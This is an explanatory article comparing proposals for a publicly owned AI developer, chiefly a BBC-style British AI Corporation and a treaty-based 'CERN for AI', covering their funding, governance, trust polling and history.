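# Designs for a public AI institution: the BBC, CERN, Airbus and Galileo models compared

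## What a public AI body is and why governments are asked to build one

A public AI body is an institution with a public mandate that builds or runs artificial intelligence systems. The few that exist are small. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, make nearly all of the most capable AI models, and since about 2018 a growing number of economists, computer scientists and policy analysts have urged governments to set up a public developer alongside them. Most of these proposals are based on an older institution: the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster; CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded by treaty; Airbus, the aircraft maker that several European governments backed together; or Galileo, the satellite navigation system that the European Union owns. These institutions differ widely in ownership, budget and product, so the choice among them determines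 much of what a government would set up.

### What counts as a public AI body

Definitions of "public AI" are looser than this. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, apply the term to publicly accessible models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. It could be a chatbot service for everyone, a national agency like a health service, or something like a library that helps people use many models. The Public AI Network (2024), which promotes the idea, asks for access for everyone, free or at cost, ultimate public control, and funding that keeps the system from later passing into private ownership. Tarkowski and Sieker (2026), in *European Public AI*, a policy brief for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, also require open access and public control, and add a public mission.

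A private charity could meet some of these tests. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes its OLMo models in full, and *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) places OLMo on the fifth level of a six-level scale of publicness. OLMo misses the sixth level because it relies on commercial computing, while Spain's Alia reaches it with public data, models and computers. The term "public AI body" is narrower and covers only an institution that answers to one or more governments and builds or runs AI itself.

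That separates it from a regulator, which limits what companies may build or sell and has no model of its own. According to Vincent and colleagues, regulators miss the practical knowledge that comes from building a system but avoid the expense and legal liability of running one. A government AI safety institute is closer to the technology because its staff test models, but other organisations own those models. The Public AI Network's 2024 chart lists the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) as a public auditing service and has no entry for a complete public AI utility.

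Grant programmes pay other organisations to build models. The EU gave nearly €40 million to OpenEuroLLM, a three-year project that began in early 2025 to make open multilingual models, and its Large AI Grand Challenge awarded four companies €1 million and eight million computing hours. Tarkowski and Sieker call such efforts important first steps that cannot by themselves produce globally competitive models. Once a grant ends, there is also no institution responsible for replacing outdated models.

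A government can subsidise a private company to build AI, but the company's owners can then sell it. Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, give the example of Silo, a Finnish AI company that had the support of Finnish and EU supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD bought it. A government could instead take shares in AI companies, as the US senator Bernie Sanders proposed in 2026 with a public wealth fund that would take 50% of the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's goals but expect the fund to give government a reason to protect the companies' valuations. They note that the oil holdings of Norway's wealth fund do not seem to have made oil companies greener. They would tax the AI companies and have public institutions build models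 separately.

This last distinction is the hardest to draw. An Airbus-style company could have private firms among its members, and the laboratory that European governments launched in Paris in December 2026 draws on private money, but both take their mandate from governments.

### The technical facts

Developers make a large AI model in stages. The first and usually most expensive is pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights. Later training adapts the model to particular uses. Training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Developers often measure the computing power used, or compute, in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. If the Grand Challenge's eight million hours are GPU-hours, they equal roughly 900 chips running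 nonstop for a year. OpenAI reportedly needed around 100,000 GPUs, across two training runs, for its 2025 model GPT-5.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable in existence at the time, so the models that qualify change as better ones appear. One rough marker is the amount of computation used in training. Tarkowski and Sieker cite a count of 33 models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations by June 2025, a level that GPT-4 was the first to reach, in 2023. Two of the 33 were European, both from the French company Mistral.

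An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone may download and run. Sieker and colleagues reserve "open source" for the rarer models whose developers also release the code, training data and documentation. A hospital or ministry that has only the weights can run and adapt the model on its own machines, but it cannot check the training data or rebuild the model.

Costs favour the largest AI firms. Researchers have found that models improve predictably with more data, parameters and compute (the "scaling laws"), so firms that spend more can build more capable models. The developer also pays for pre-training only once, however many people use the model. If a leading frontier model costs $2 billion, the figure Tan and colleagues use, a company with 100 million customers recovers that at $20 each, while a company with one million needs $2,000 each. Large firms also collect more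 feedback from users, which helps them improve the next version. Tan and colleagues report that ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while Mistral's chatbot had under 4% even in France. By comparison, they put the usual public effort at perhaps $30 million for a model or $500 million for a data centre.

However, a developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one at much lower cost, a technique called distillation. Tarkowski and Sieker take the Chinese company DeepSeek's models as a sign that latecomers can get close to the leaders with modest resources. But because distillation needs a larger model to imitate, it makes following the leaders cheaper and does much less for anyone who wants to lead.

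### Three reasons for public provision

The argument for a public AI body based on public trust comes mostly from Britain. In a 2024 essay for the London think tank Chatham House, Brandon Jackson argued that a new technology raises productivity only once people trust it enough to use it throughout the economy, and that neither companies nor ministers had earned that trust. He cited polling in which 18% of the British public trusted technology companies to build AI responsibly and 14% trusted the government to regulate it responsibly. As a remedy, he proposed a British AI Corporation modelled on the BBC. Later evidence supports the link between trust and use. In a Tony Blair Institute survey of more than 3,700 adults, reported in Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*, 38% saw AI mainly as an economic risk and 20% as an opportunity, and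 lack of trust was the greatest barrier to use. Margetts and Mökander (2025), in *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, relayed the institute's warning that distrust would undermine the government's plans for growth.

The argument from there to a public developer is weaker. Neither of Jackson's two trust figures measures confidence in such a body, and the 14% arguably counts against it, since people who doubt that the state can regulate AI may well doubt that it can build AI. Jackson answers that trust would come from the institution's charter, its independence and a habit of admitting mistakes in public, rather than from how people feel about the government of the day. That is possible, and the BBC is the obvious precedent, but a new institution would have to earn that trust over years.

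Governments themselves most readily cite dependence on foreign suppliers as the reason to build a public AI body. Tarkowski and Sieker collect figures showing that companies from outside the EU provide about 80% of the digital products, services and infrastructure that Europeans use. Europe spends €264 billion a year on cloud services and software, 83% of it with American providers. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $19 billion across the EU. Governments worry that hospitals, ministries and armed forces will come to rely on models whose prices, terms and design a few foreign companies can change at will.

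Most of these numbers describe cloud computing and software, though, and a public model developer would do little about either. It would also still buy foreign chips. Tarkowski and Sieker accept this. By sovereignty they mean keeping critical services running under stress, and they consider full self-sufficiency neither realistic nor desirable. The argument therefore supports the more modest aim of having at least one good model that no foreign company can withdraw or reprice. Downloading a foreign open-weight model achieves part of that, since nobody can take back a copy running on a ministry's own machines, but it doesn't guarantee access to the next version. Nathan Sanders and Schneier support public AI but are wary of the sovereignty argument. They describe "sovereign AI" as often a sales pitch by large technology companies, one that commits public money without guaranteeing public control.

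There are two economic arguments for a public AI body. Tan and colleagues base theirs on the theory of public goods. A trained model is non-rival, meaning one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and its benefits spread well beyond the people who pay for it. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and is worth $10 billion to society, but its developer could collect only $1.5 billion from customers. No company would train it, even though doing so would leave society $8 billion better off. Tan and colleagues conclude that the market will produce too few such models and that those it does produce will be too closed.

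This only partly fits the real market. Companies already spend enormous sums training frontier models, so any shortage must be in open models or in uses that earn little, such as small languages. Tan and colleagues concede that there is no shortage of good-enough open models. Model weights are non-rival, but running a model is rival because each answer uses chips that could be serving someone else. A public body that offered a free chatbot would therefore face higher costs as more people used it.

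The other version is the public option, an optional public service offered alongside private ones. Schneier and Sanders, in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, compare it to a public health-insurance option. The public model sets a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice that private companies have to match or lose customers. The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle had earlier described how this works for broadcasting and social media. Coyle (2022) explains in *Does the BBC offer a model for public service digital platforms?* that when broadcasters all depend on advertising, they compete for the biggest audience. The BBC has different income and a public-service charter, so it makes rivals compete on quality, range and news as well. Coyle served as a BBC trustee for nearly eight years and admits to a predisposition in its favour. In *The Public Option*, Coyle adds that tougher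 regulation leaves the advertising model in place. This point about advertising applies imperfectly to AI, since AI companies also sell subscriptions and paid access for businesses.

The Public AI Network also argues that large AI models tend towards natural monopoly, and that today's low prices will rise once customers are locked in, as happened with app stores and social media. If competition lasts, a public option has less to correct. A public option also has to be good enough to use, and Vincent and colleagues call irrelevance perhaps the biggest risk for public AI. The best current example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public researchers built on public supercomputers. Nathan Sanders and Schneier say it is well ahead of the leading American models in transparency and respect for copyright, but concede that it does not seriously compete on performance. It can therefore put pressure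 on companies only where customers care about transparency and copyright.

Many of these arguments come from the same people. Jackson and Coyle wrote the Airbus proposal with two others, and Tarkowski and Sieker wrote both Bertelsmann papers, the earlier one with two colleagues. Agreement among these texts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent writers would be.

### From first calls to the Paris launch

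In 2018 CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, called for a "CERN for AI". The same year, Coyle called for a publicly funded rival to Google and Facebook in a Financial Times article, recorded in the Bennett School's *We need a publicly funded rival to Facebook and Google* (2018). ChatGPT's release in late 2022 shifted the discussion to language models. By February 2023 Coyle was proposing either a CERN for generative AI or a publicly funded competitor, in the Diplomatic Courier's *Preempting a Generative AI Monopoly*. A year later Taiwan had put more than $7 million into its own model to counter mainland Chinese ones, according to Sanders, Schneier and Eisen's *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy* (2024). In June 2024 Chatham House published a collection of essays by Krasodomski, Jones and colleagues (2024), including Jackson's on a British AI Corporation and Elliot Jones's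 on a CERN for AI. The next month Ursula von der Leyen, then seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025) repeated that promise in February 2025. The launch statement, quoted in PEX Network's *EU launches InvestAI & AI Champions initiatives, scraps AI Liability Directive*, also likened a planned set of very large data centres to a CERN for AI. More detailed proposals followed that year, including the Bertelsmann white paper in May and the Airbus proposal in August. France, Germany and the Commission then planned a non-profit Frontier AI Initiative for the first quarter of 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*. On 2 December 2026 seven EU countries and the Commission launched the European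 Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris, a non-profit laboratory with public computing and private money. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) presents it as a step towards technological sovereignty. Work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

### Six questions for every design

The reasons for public provision do not all point to the same institution. Winning public trust calls for products that ordinary people use and can complain about. Reducing dependence calls for capability and secure control, even at the price of some secrecy. The public-goods argument favours giving the model away, to foreign companies as well. Six questions bring out which of these aims a given design serves:

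- What does it make? It could be a chatbot for the public, a frontier model, scientific research, or computing that others use.
- Who owns it? The owner might be one state, several states under a treaty, or a company with shareholders, and this decides whether anyone can later sell it.
- Who pays? Taxes, fees from users and private partners each come with different expectations, and with different risks of drying up.
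- Who decides? Someone has to choose the director and the research agenda, and in a multinational body someone has to settle what happens when members disagree.
- Where does the work happen? A single site gathers talent. Spreading the work across member countries is easier to sell to their parliaments, which often want contracts in proportion to what they pay in.
- Who may use the results? Publishing the weights lets anyone build on them, including competitors and people with bad intentions, while restricting access weakens the claim that the model is a public good.

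## A national public-service developer modelled on the BBC

The design based on the BBC mainly addresses the problem of public trust. One country would own the body, which would make products for ordinary people, businesses and public services. Much of the case rests on the BBC's early history. Brandon Jackson, whose essay on a British AI Corporation (BAIC) appeared in the collection by Krasodomski and colleagues, had studied the public adoption of radio for a master's degree at Cambridge.

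### The proposed British AI Corporation

A charter would commit the BAIC to building AI systems that strengthen fairness, honesty and creativity throughout the UK. Jackson takes this to mean that the systems should reduce inequality, spread accurate information and help artists instead of automating their work. The corporation would also open up decisions that AI companies usually make in private, such as which problems to work on and whether a model's answers fit shared values.

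The government would provide about £250 million in start-up funding. According to a footnote, this figure is based on employing 500 people at an average salary of £100,000 a year for five years. Salaries would therefore use up the whole sum, leaving nothing for chips, data, offices, or employers' taxes and pensions. The BAIC would also get preferential access to the supercomputers that the UK was building with public money, such as a £225 million machine in Bristol, on condition that it kept to its mission.

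After the start-up period, most of the developer's income would come from people and organisations using its products. It would also compete for government contracts, and the public would own the resulting software. As an example of current practice, Jackson cites a contract worth up to £330 million for a National Health Service data platform, which went to a group of companies led by the American firm Palantir.

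Some of the BAIC's other tasks would cost it money. It would voluntarily pay cultural institutions for access to their collections, whereas many AI companies take data from the internet without permission. It would build tools that make it easier to switch between models, so that small firms could compete. If one of its functions turned out to make society less fair, it could change the price to discourage use, or switch the function off.

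Jackson promises "world-class AI systems" but doesn't say whether the BAIC would pre-train its own models or adapt existing ones, and whether its budget looks adequate depends on which it does. An earlier plan for a British national laboratory, Sentinel, used the London AI company DeepMind as its yardstick. According to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*, the plan put DeepMind's budget at about £1 billion a year before its merger with Google, and treated a laboratory too small to matter globally as not worth funding. The BAIC's seed money comes to £50 million a year, a twentieth of DeepMind's budget. Sentinel was meant to work at the cutting edge, so its standard seems about right if the BAIC tries to train frontier models, but is too strict if it adapts open-weight models into useful products.

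### Whether adoption depends on trust

Jackson's two trust figures, 18% for technology companies and 14% for government, come from an October 2023 poll. YouGov (2023) asked 2,805 adults in Great Britain how much confidence they had in the ability of "current and future UK governments" to regulate AI effectively. Because the question included future governments, the 14% reflects more than opinion of the ministers then in office. The figure also varied little by party. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* gives 17% for Conservative voters and 13% for Labour voters.

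Jackson also says that 18% of British people are optimistic about AI. YouGov's figure is 16%, but the error doesn't affect the argument. The poll does support Jackson's complaint that policymakers had neglected the public's main worries. When AI came up, half of respondents first thought of everyday matters such as jobs and society, and only 18% first thought of risks to humanity's survival.

Later polling makes the link between trust and use look looser than Jackson suggests. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 34% of UK adults said they used AI frequently, while only 18% trusted it to make decisions or take actions. But Jackson's claim is about deep adoption, and the survey is consistent with that, since 72% would not trust AI to act for them without their approval. People may be happy to have a chatbot draft a letter and still refuse to let it manage their money. If most of the economic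 gain comes from delegating whole tasks, distrust could limit it considerably.

Even then, a public developer is only one possible remedy. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* also links adoption to trust, but recommends public engagement and a focus on uses that matter to people. A government could do both with privately made models. Jackson would reply that the problem is the makers' motives, and that public engagement doesn't change who profits.

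### How the early BBC worked

In Jackson's account, Britain founded the BBC in 1922 as a public answer to American commercial radio. The BBC received a share of the income from every radio set sold, which gave it a reason to make programmes people wanted. Radio ownership and manufacturing grew quickly.

The BBC began in 1922 as a private firm, the British Broadcasting Company. Radio manufacturers, including Marconi, formed it because few people would buy a set with nothing to listen to. As Jackson says, it received a royalty on the sets that its member companies sold. It also received half of the ten-shilling licence fee that the Post Office charged for owning a receiver, which Jackson leaves out. The royalty worked badly, partly because many listeners avoided it by assembling their own sets from parts. The government abolished it in 1924, and the company then relied mainly on the licence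 fee. On 1 January 1927, a public corporation under a Royal Charter replaced the company.

Jackson calls growth-based funding one of the secrets of the BBC's early success and wants to combine it with a public charter, but the royalty belonged to the private company and ended before the public corporation existed. The corporation still had a financial interest in adoption, because licence income rose as more households bought radios. But the licence was a compulsory charge for owning a set, so listeners who disliked the programmes couldn't stop paying and keep using the radio, whereas a BAIC customer could cancel and switch to ChatGPT immediately.

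The BBC's public-service ambition predates its charter. John Reith, who ran the private company and then became the corporation's first director-general, wanted to bring the best of human knowledge into as many homes as possible. He could pursue this at the company because it had no domestic competitor and its dividends were capped, which suggests that the monopoly mattered at least as much as the legal form.

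The claim about adoption also has a problem. Jackson says that radio was an overnight commercial success in the United States, which had no equivalent of the BBC, so fast adoption there can't have depended on a public broadcaster. The BBC may well have given Britain better and more trusted radio, but that is a separate benefit from getting people to buy radio sets.

### Income from users and the mission

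A public body that depends on income from use can't go on making things that nobody wants, as a grant-funded one can. But Jackson also wants the charter to keep the BAIC away from the most profitable or amusing uses of AI, which would bring in the most money. Usage income rewards a developer only for meeting people's wants, not their needs. Reith drew that distinction when he said of early listeners that "few knew what they wanted, fewer what they needed".

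If salaries came to £50 million a year and subscriptions were £10 a month, the BAIC would need about 417,000 paying customers to cover salaries alone, before buying any data or paying for the computing behind each answer. All of those customers could use free competitors instead. If managers found that a popular function was making hiring less fair, for example, they could switch it off, as Jackson intends, but they would lose part of the income that pays the staff. Paying for cultural data would also strain the BAIC's finances, since some rivals avoid that cost. The design could still work, but someone would have to set aside money for when the mission and the income conflict, and the proposal has no such fund once the seed money runs out.

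Government contracts could fill the gap, since a single contract the size of the NHS one would be worth more than all the seed funding. But ministries would then be the BAIC's most important customers, which would make them hard to refuse. The BAIC would also have to compete with subsidised companies. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* offers support to private start-ups working on problems such as NHS waiting lists and cyber security, which is close to the work Jackson had in mind for a public developer.

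A talk later the same year, *Expanding Access to Public AI Models* (Jackson, 2024), developed the funding idea further. Jackson argues that public infrastructure charges its users to cover operating costs, as any utility does, and earns its public status by reinvesting revenue in the networks it depends on. For AI, the payments to cultural institutions would be one such reinvestment. This explains the purpose of the income better, but it still assumes a surplus to reinvest, which a new developer with free competitors may not have for years.

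Jackson was also lead author of the Public AI Network's white paper of August 2024, according to the Aspen Institute. The white paper replaces the British corporation with principles that any country could apply, including affordable access for everyone. That principle adds to the financial pressure on a body funded by charges, which must keep prices low enough for everyone to use the service but high enough to cover its costs. By August 2025 Jackson had co-written the Airbus proposal, which relies on several countries instead of one.

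The licence fee is still the modern BBC's main source of funds, but its commercial arm has paid about £860 million in dividends since 2016 to support public services, according to the UK government's *Britain's Story* (2025). Some of the BBC's defenders oppose much more commercialisation. The Media Reform Coalition's *A blueprint for permanent decline* attacks the government for emphasising commercial funding and abandoning universality. Jackson's plan would start with commercial funding.

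### How much a charter protects

A Royal Charter sets out the BBC's mission, governance and funding, and lets its managers run the organisation without taking instructions from ministers. This protection has limits that matter for a public AI developer modelled on the BBC.

The BBC's current charter expires on 31 December 2027, and the BBC would legally cease to exist if no new one replaced it. The government accepts that an end date creates uncertainty and, in some commentators' view, an opportunity for political interference. The government also appoints five of the board's ten non-executive members, including the chair. The British Broadcasting Challenge's *BBC Charter Review*, a campaign page, calls for a permanent BBC free from government influence. The Bank of England and the British Film Institute already have charters without an expiry date. The government is considering a different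 charter length but insists on regular reviews.

Charter renewal can also change the mission itself, as it did with the BBC's role in technology. The charter that ran until the end of 2016 made it one of the BBC's public purposes to bring people the benefits of new communications technologies. Chivers (2026) points out in *A blueprint for permanent decline* that the next charter moved this to a separate clause, just as large technology companies were consolidating their hold on digital platforms. A future government could do the same to a BAIC's commitment to fairness.

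The BBC's licence-fee income has fallen by more than 30% in real terms over a decade, and funding freezes have made it harder for the BBC to offer a full range of programmes. This is the best argument for Jackson's funding model, because ministers would find it much harder to put financial pressure on a corporation that earned its own income. But the BAIC would still need the public supercomputers, and Jackson makes access to them conditional on compliance with the mission. Whoever judged compliance could cut off its computing, so the charter would do little to protect the BAIC if a minister made that judgement.

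The BBC's recent record also suggests that legal independence doesn't secure lasting trust. The BBC remains one of Britain's most trusted news providers, and 94% of adults use its services in an average month. Yet the share of people who trust BBC News has fallen by 15 percentage points since 2018. Other news organisations have seen similar declines, so much of the fall may have causes outside the BBC, though the government also blames editorial failings and staff misconduct. A public AI developer would presumably have failures of its own.

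### Scarce frequencies and a national audience

Early radio had two features that helped the BBC and that AI lacks. First, stations transmitting on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so some authority had to decide who could broadcast, and the Post Office licensed a single broadcaster. Second, although listeners with good sets could pick up stations on the Continent, most of a British transmitter's audience was in Britain, where the state could collect the licence fee.

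Nothing comparable limits the number of AI models. A British user can reach an American or Chinese chatbot over the internet as easily as a British one, or run an open-weight model at home. Public computing is perhaps the closest match to a frequency, since the government controls it and can grant the BAIC special access. But private companies can buy their own chips, so favouring the BAIC doesn't keep anyone else out. A government could recreate the licence fee with a charge on devices or AI subscriptions. It would then be taxing people's use of foreign services to pay for a domestic one they might never use, which is much harder to defend when people have plenty of alternatives.

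The BBC has been losing these advantages. Broadcast television reached 92% of people in the UK in an average week in 2015 and 54% in 2025, according to the House of Lords committee quoted in UK Parliament's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026). The committee expects the BBC to rely more on platforms such as YouTube, which would weaken its control over how its programmes appear and its direct relationship with audiences. A BAIC would start in roughly the BBC's current position, competing for attention with much larger foreign companies, but without having had the BBC's early decades as the only broadcaster.

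The journalist Gideon Lichfield, in the World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025), supports the general idea of public AI but finds "no really good historical parallel" for it, the BBC included. That seems right if a parallel must have similar funding and a similar market. The BBC is still a useful model for narrower features, such as a written mission, complaints procedures and a regulator that checks performance against the charter.

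### The BBC's own role in AI

The BBC could take on some of this work without a new corporation, and in 2024 it was considering building its own language model. *Britain’s BBC considers building in-house AI model* (James, Reuters) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the BBC was looking at training one on text. The model would not have been a public option, because only the BBC would have had access to its output. An executive had told a parliamentary committee that the BBC was looking at generative AI as a tool to support production. The Financial Times also reported talks about selling technology companies access to the BBC's archives, but the BBC said it had no agreement allowing anyone to train commercial models on them. The archives would be an obvious purchase for a BAIC that wanted to pay for cultural data.

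In its plans for the next BBC charter, published on 16 December 2025, the UK government suggested that the BBC could help teach the public about AI. The options include a new duty to develop the public's digital skills, including in AI, and a requirement to explain in accessible terms how the BBC uses AI itself. Ofcom, the communications regulator, might enforce the second. The BBC had already made transparency central to the AI principles it published in 2024, but the government had heard concerns that nobody could formally hold it to them. In one current pilot, generative AI turns live radio commentary on English Football League matches into text for the BBC's sports app, and journalists oversee the results.

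The BBC has done this kind of teaching before. In the early 1980s its Computer Literacy Project combined television programmes about computing with a home computer, the BBC Micro. Acorn, a private company in Cambridge, designed and manufactured the machine to the BBC's requirements, and later developed the Arm chip design now found in most mobile phones. In one respect the project is a better precedent for AI than the founding of the BBC, because home computing was already a competitive market with foreign suppliers. The BBC chose a product, put its name on it and taught people to use it, and left the manufacturing to a company that already knew how to do it.

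David Reid, a professor at Liverpool Hope University, wants to repeat this for AI. In May 2026 he called on the BBC's incoming director-general, Matt Brittin, to explore a service named "Reith 2.0" (Liverpool Hope University, *Liverpool Hope academic calls on incoming BBC Director General*, 2026). It would combine a language model with educational material and draw on trusted archives. Reid suggests starting with an existing open-weight model on computers under trusted UK control, and rules out building a frontier model from scratch as the first step.

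Reith 2.0 would avoid the largest cost of the BAIC and start with a name that people know. It would do less to reduce dependence on foreign developers, since someone else would still have to make each new model. It would also put the BBC's name on a chatbot's mistakes, which is a risk for an organisation whose main asset is accurate news.

Funding is the more immediate obstacle. The BBC is already trying to save £700 million a year by March 2028. The Lords committee said in September 2026 that any new duties in technology or media literacy must come with adequate funding, or with an admission that the BBC will do less elsewhere. Two weeks later a House of Commons committee warned of managed decline and urged the BBC to look for new revenue (UK Parliament, *BBC Royal Charter Review*, 2026). In November the BBC's auditor, the National Audit Office, said further savings could reduce the broadcaster's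 data and cyber capability and delay the replacement of ageing technology (Priestley, *Report warns of risks to BBC's tech infrastructure from proposed savings*, 2026).

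## A treaty-based research laboratory modelled on CERN

CERN has 25 member countries, whereas a body modelled on the BBC would belong to one. Particle physics needed machines that no single European state could afford, and supporters of a "CERN for AI" think AI has reached the same point. The name covers several plans: a European research laboratory, an international laboratory that studies the safety of other people's models, and a developer of frontier models.

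### How CERN works

CERN took about five years to set up. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints the main documents. The physicist Louis de Broglie sent a message to a cultural conference in Lausanne in 1949, and UNESCO passed a resolution in Florence in 1950. European governments signed an interim agreement in February 1952 and the convention in July 1953. Twelve states founded the laboratory: Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the UK and Yugoslavia. The convention entered into force on 29 September 1954.

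CERN has 25 member states, according to its *Our Member States*, with Estonia having joined in 2024 and Slovenia in 2025. Many accounts give out-of-date figures, such as 23 in a 2024 essay for Chatham House and 24 from the Centre for Future Generations. Another 11 countries, including India, Brazil and Ukraine, are associate members. States can also leave, as Yugoslavia did in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain rejoined in 1983.

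CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) confines the organisation to "pure scientific and fundamental" research, mainly on high-energy particles. CERN may not do work for military requirements, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

A Council of the member states runs CERN. Each state has one vote and may send up to two delegates. By custom, according to CERN's *Our Governance*, one delegate represents the government and the other represents the country's scientists. The Chatham House essay describes the Council as working by simple majority, which is true of most decisions but leaves out the important ones:

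- Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the states present and voting.
- The budget needs two-thirds of the states present and voting.
- A new research programme, the choice or dismissal of a director-general, and the scale of contributions need two-thirds of all members, which is now 17 of 25.
- Admitting a new member or amending the convention needs every member's agreement.

In practice the Council tries to get close to unanimity on everything.

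Members pay roughly in proportion to national income. CERN lists total member contributions of 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026, of which Germany pays 20.4%, the UK 15.1%, France 13.0% and Estonia 0.17%. Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia, but each country has one vote. Large contributors have some extra protection in the Finance Committee, which makes recommendations to the Council. A recommendation on CERN's *Annual Progress Report* (2026), for example, needed support from a majority of states that together pay at least 51% of all contributions. Germany, the UK and France pay a combined 48.5%, so under that rule they could block a recommendation with the help of almost any fourth country.

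CERN's director-general and staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments must not try to influence them. A member can withdraw by giving between one and two years' notice, depending on the time of year.

### The case for copying it

The most direct argument for a treaty comes from Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, the confederation of AI laboratories formerly called CLAIRE. They see Europe's position today as very similar to that after the Second World War, when its best physicists were leaving for the United States and no European country alone could match the American or Soviet effort. Now European researchers work at practically every leading American AI company, and Europe relies on systems that others build. Hoos and Irgens want a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to found its own research centre.

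CAIRNE attributes CERN's success to six features:

1. An international treaty established it, which gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
2. It is independent of industry, of individual countries and of bodies such as the European Commission, and it takes only public money.
3. Each country appoints both a political and a scientific delegate to its governing body.
4. The treaty makes its funding large, stable and long-term, so that projects can last for decades.
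5. It brings talent, money and equipment together in one place.
6. Scientists come from all over Europe for a time and then take what they have learned back to their home institutions.

A practical advantage of this design is that the EU need not be the founder. Britain, Switzerland and Norway belong to CERN, and a new treaty could include them from the start. A few willing governments could also begin without waiting for the others. Seven states had to ratify CERN's convention before it entered into force, and they had to include Switzerland and cover 75% of the contributions.

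Some evidence suggests that the design also works outside physics. Jones notes in the Chatham House essay that organisations in molecular biology and astronomy explicitly modelled themselves on CERN. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) credits one of them, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), with the experimental data behind AlphaFold, the protein-structure model whose creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry. A private company, Google DeepMind, built AlphaFold, so the example shows that a treaty laboratory can produce data of great value for AI, but not whether one could build such a model.

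The six features are mostly accurate, but the one about funding overstates what the treaty does. Members must pay their share of the budget, but the Council decides how large the budget is, and a state that objects can leave. In 2024 Germany's research ministry said publicly that it could not afford its expected share of the Future Circular Collider, CERN's proposed next accelerator. That share was €4–5 billion of an estimated €16 billion, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe’s nuclear research organisation*. So the treaty seems to protect funding for running an existing laboratory much better than funding for its next big machine. An AI laboratory would have to make such purchases far more often, because AI chips become outdated within a few years.

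The ban on private money is also less strict than Hoos and Irgens suggest, since the convention lets a director-general accept gifts that come without conflicting conditions. A treaty laboratory could therefore take philanthropic money without giving up the design.

The larger problem is sovereignty, the main reason Hoos and Irgens give for acting. CERN restored Europe to the front rank of a science, but it was never a programme for atomic independence. Its convention limited it to fundamental physics and excluded weapons work, and European countries developed nuclear power through other institutions. The World Wide Web, which Hoos and Irgens cite as one of CERN's unexpected successes, was invented there and made available to everyone, and the companies that made the most money from it were American. A CERN for AI that published everything could easily have the same result. That would still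 greatly benefit the world, and it might bring researchers back to Europe, but it would do less to reduce dependence on foreign companies. A laboratory that kept its best results in Europe might do more, but it would have to give up open publication, one of CERN's central rules.

### A shared laboratory for AI safety

Other supporters want an international laboratory that leaves most model-building to companies and studies how to make AI safe. The American computer scientist Gary Marcus argues that such a body could advance safety research further than any one company or country can. Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI safety institute, has argued that it would allow safer research in a controlled, centralised setting without a profit motive.

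Marcus wants the laboratory to practise scientific openness, which fits CERN's duty to publish, but Hogarth's controlled setting suggests that some work would not be shared outside the laboratory.

According to Jones, such a laboratory might make tests of how reliably models behave, tools for auditing them, and datasets for detecting harmful biases. Anyone could use these, so companies have limited reason to pay for them. A laboratory with access to several companies' models could also compare them under the same conditions, which no single company can do.

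Jones says that to do this well, the laboratory would need privileged access to the companies' newest models, as well as training data and details of how each model works. For some tests, researchers might need a full copy of a model. Companies would reasonably worry about theft, since a stolen copy could help competitors and put a powerful model into circulation before testing was finished. By 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had voluntarily promised to open their models to selected researchers. Jones doubts these promises will mean much without regulation, and points to aerospace, where manufacturers have to share safety information.

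Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model do, may not require the latest models, so a laboratory could start with this research on open-weight models. The laboratory would learn a good deal about how models work in general, but it could not tell governments whether the newest closed model was safe to release.

### Where AI differs from particle physics

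CERN's main job is to provide machines that physicists cannot get elsewhere. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped design and build its Large Hadron Collider over about a decade. AI has no equivalent machine, because developers train models on large numbers of similar chips, which a government can buy in stages, rent, or spread across several sites.

Supporters have two replies. Jones points out that modular hardware should make an AI laboratory quicker to build than a collider. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank with its own blueprint for a CERN for AI that builds frontier models, argues in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* that frontier research still benefits from putting chips and researchers together. It cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and adds that even DeepSeek, famous for its efficiency, needed infrastructure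 worth billions of dollars.

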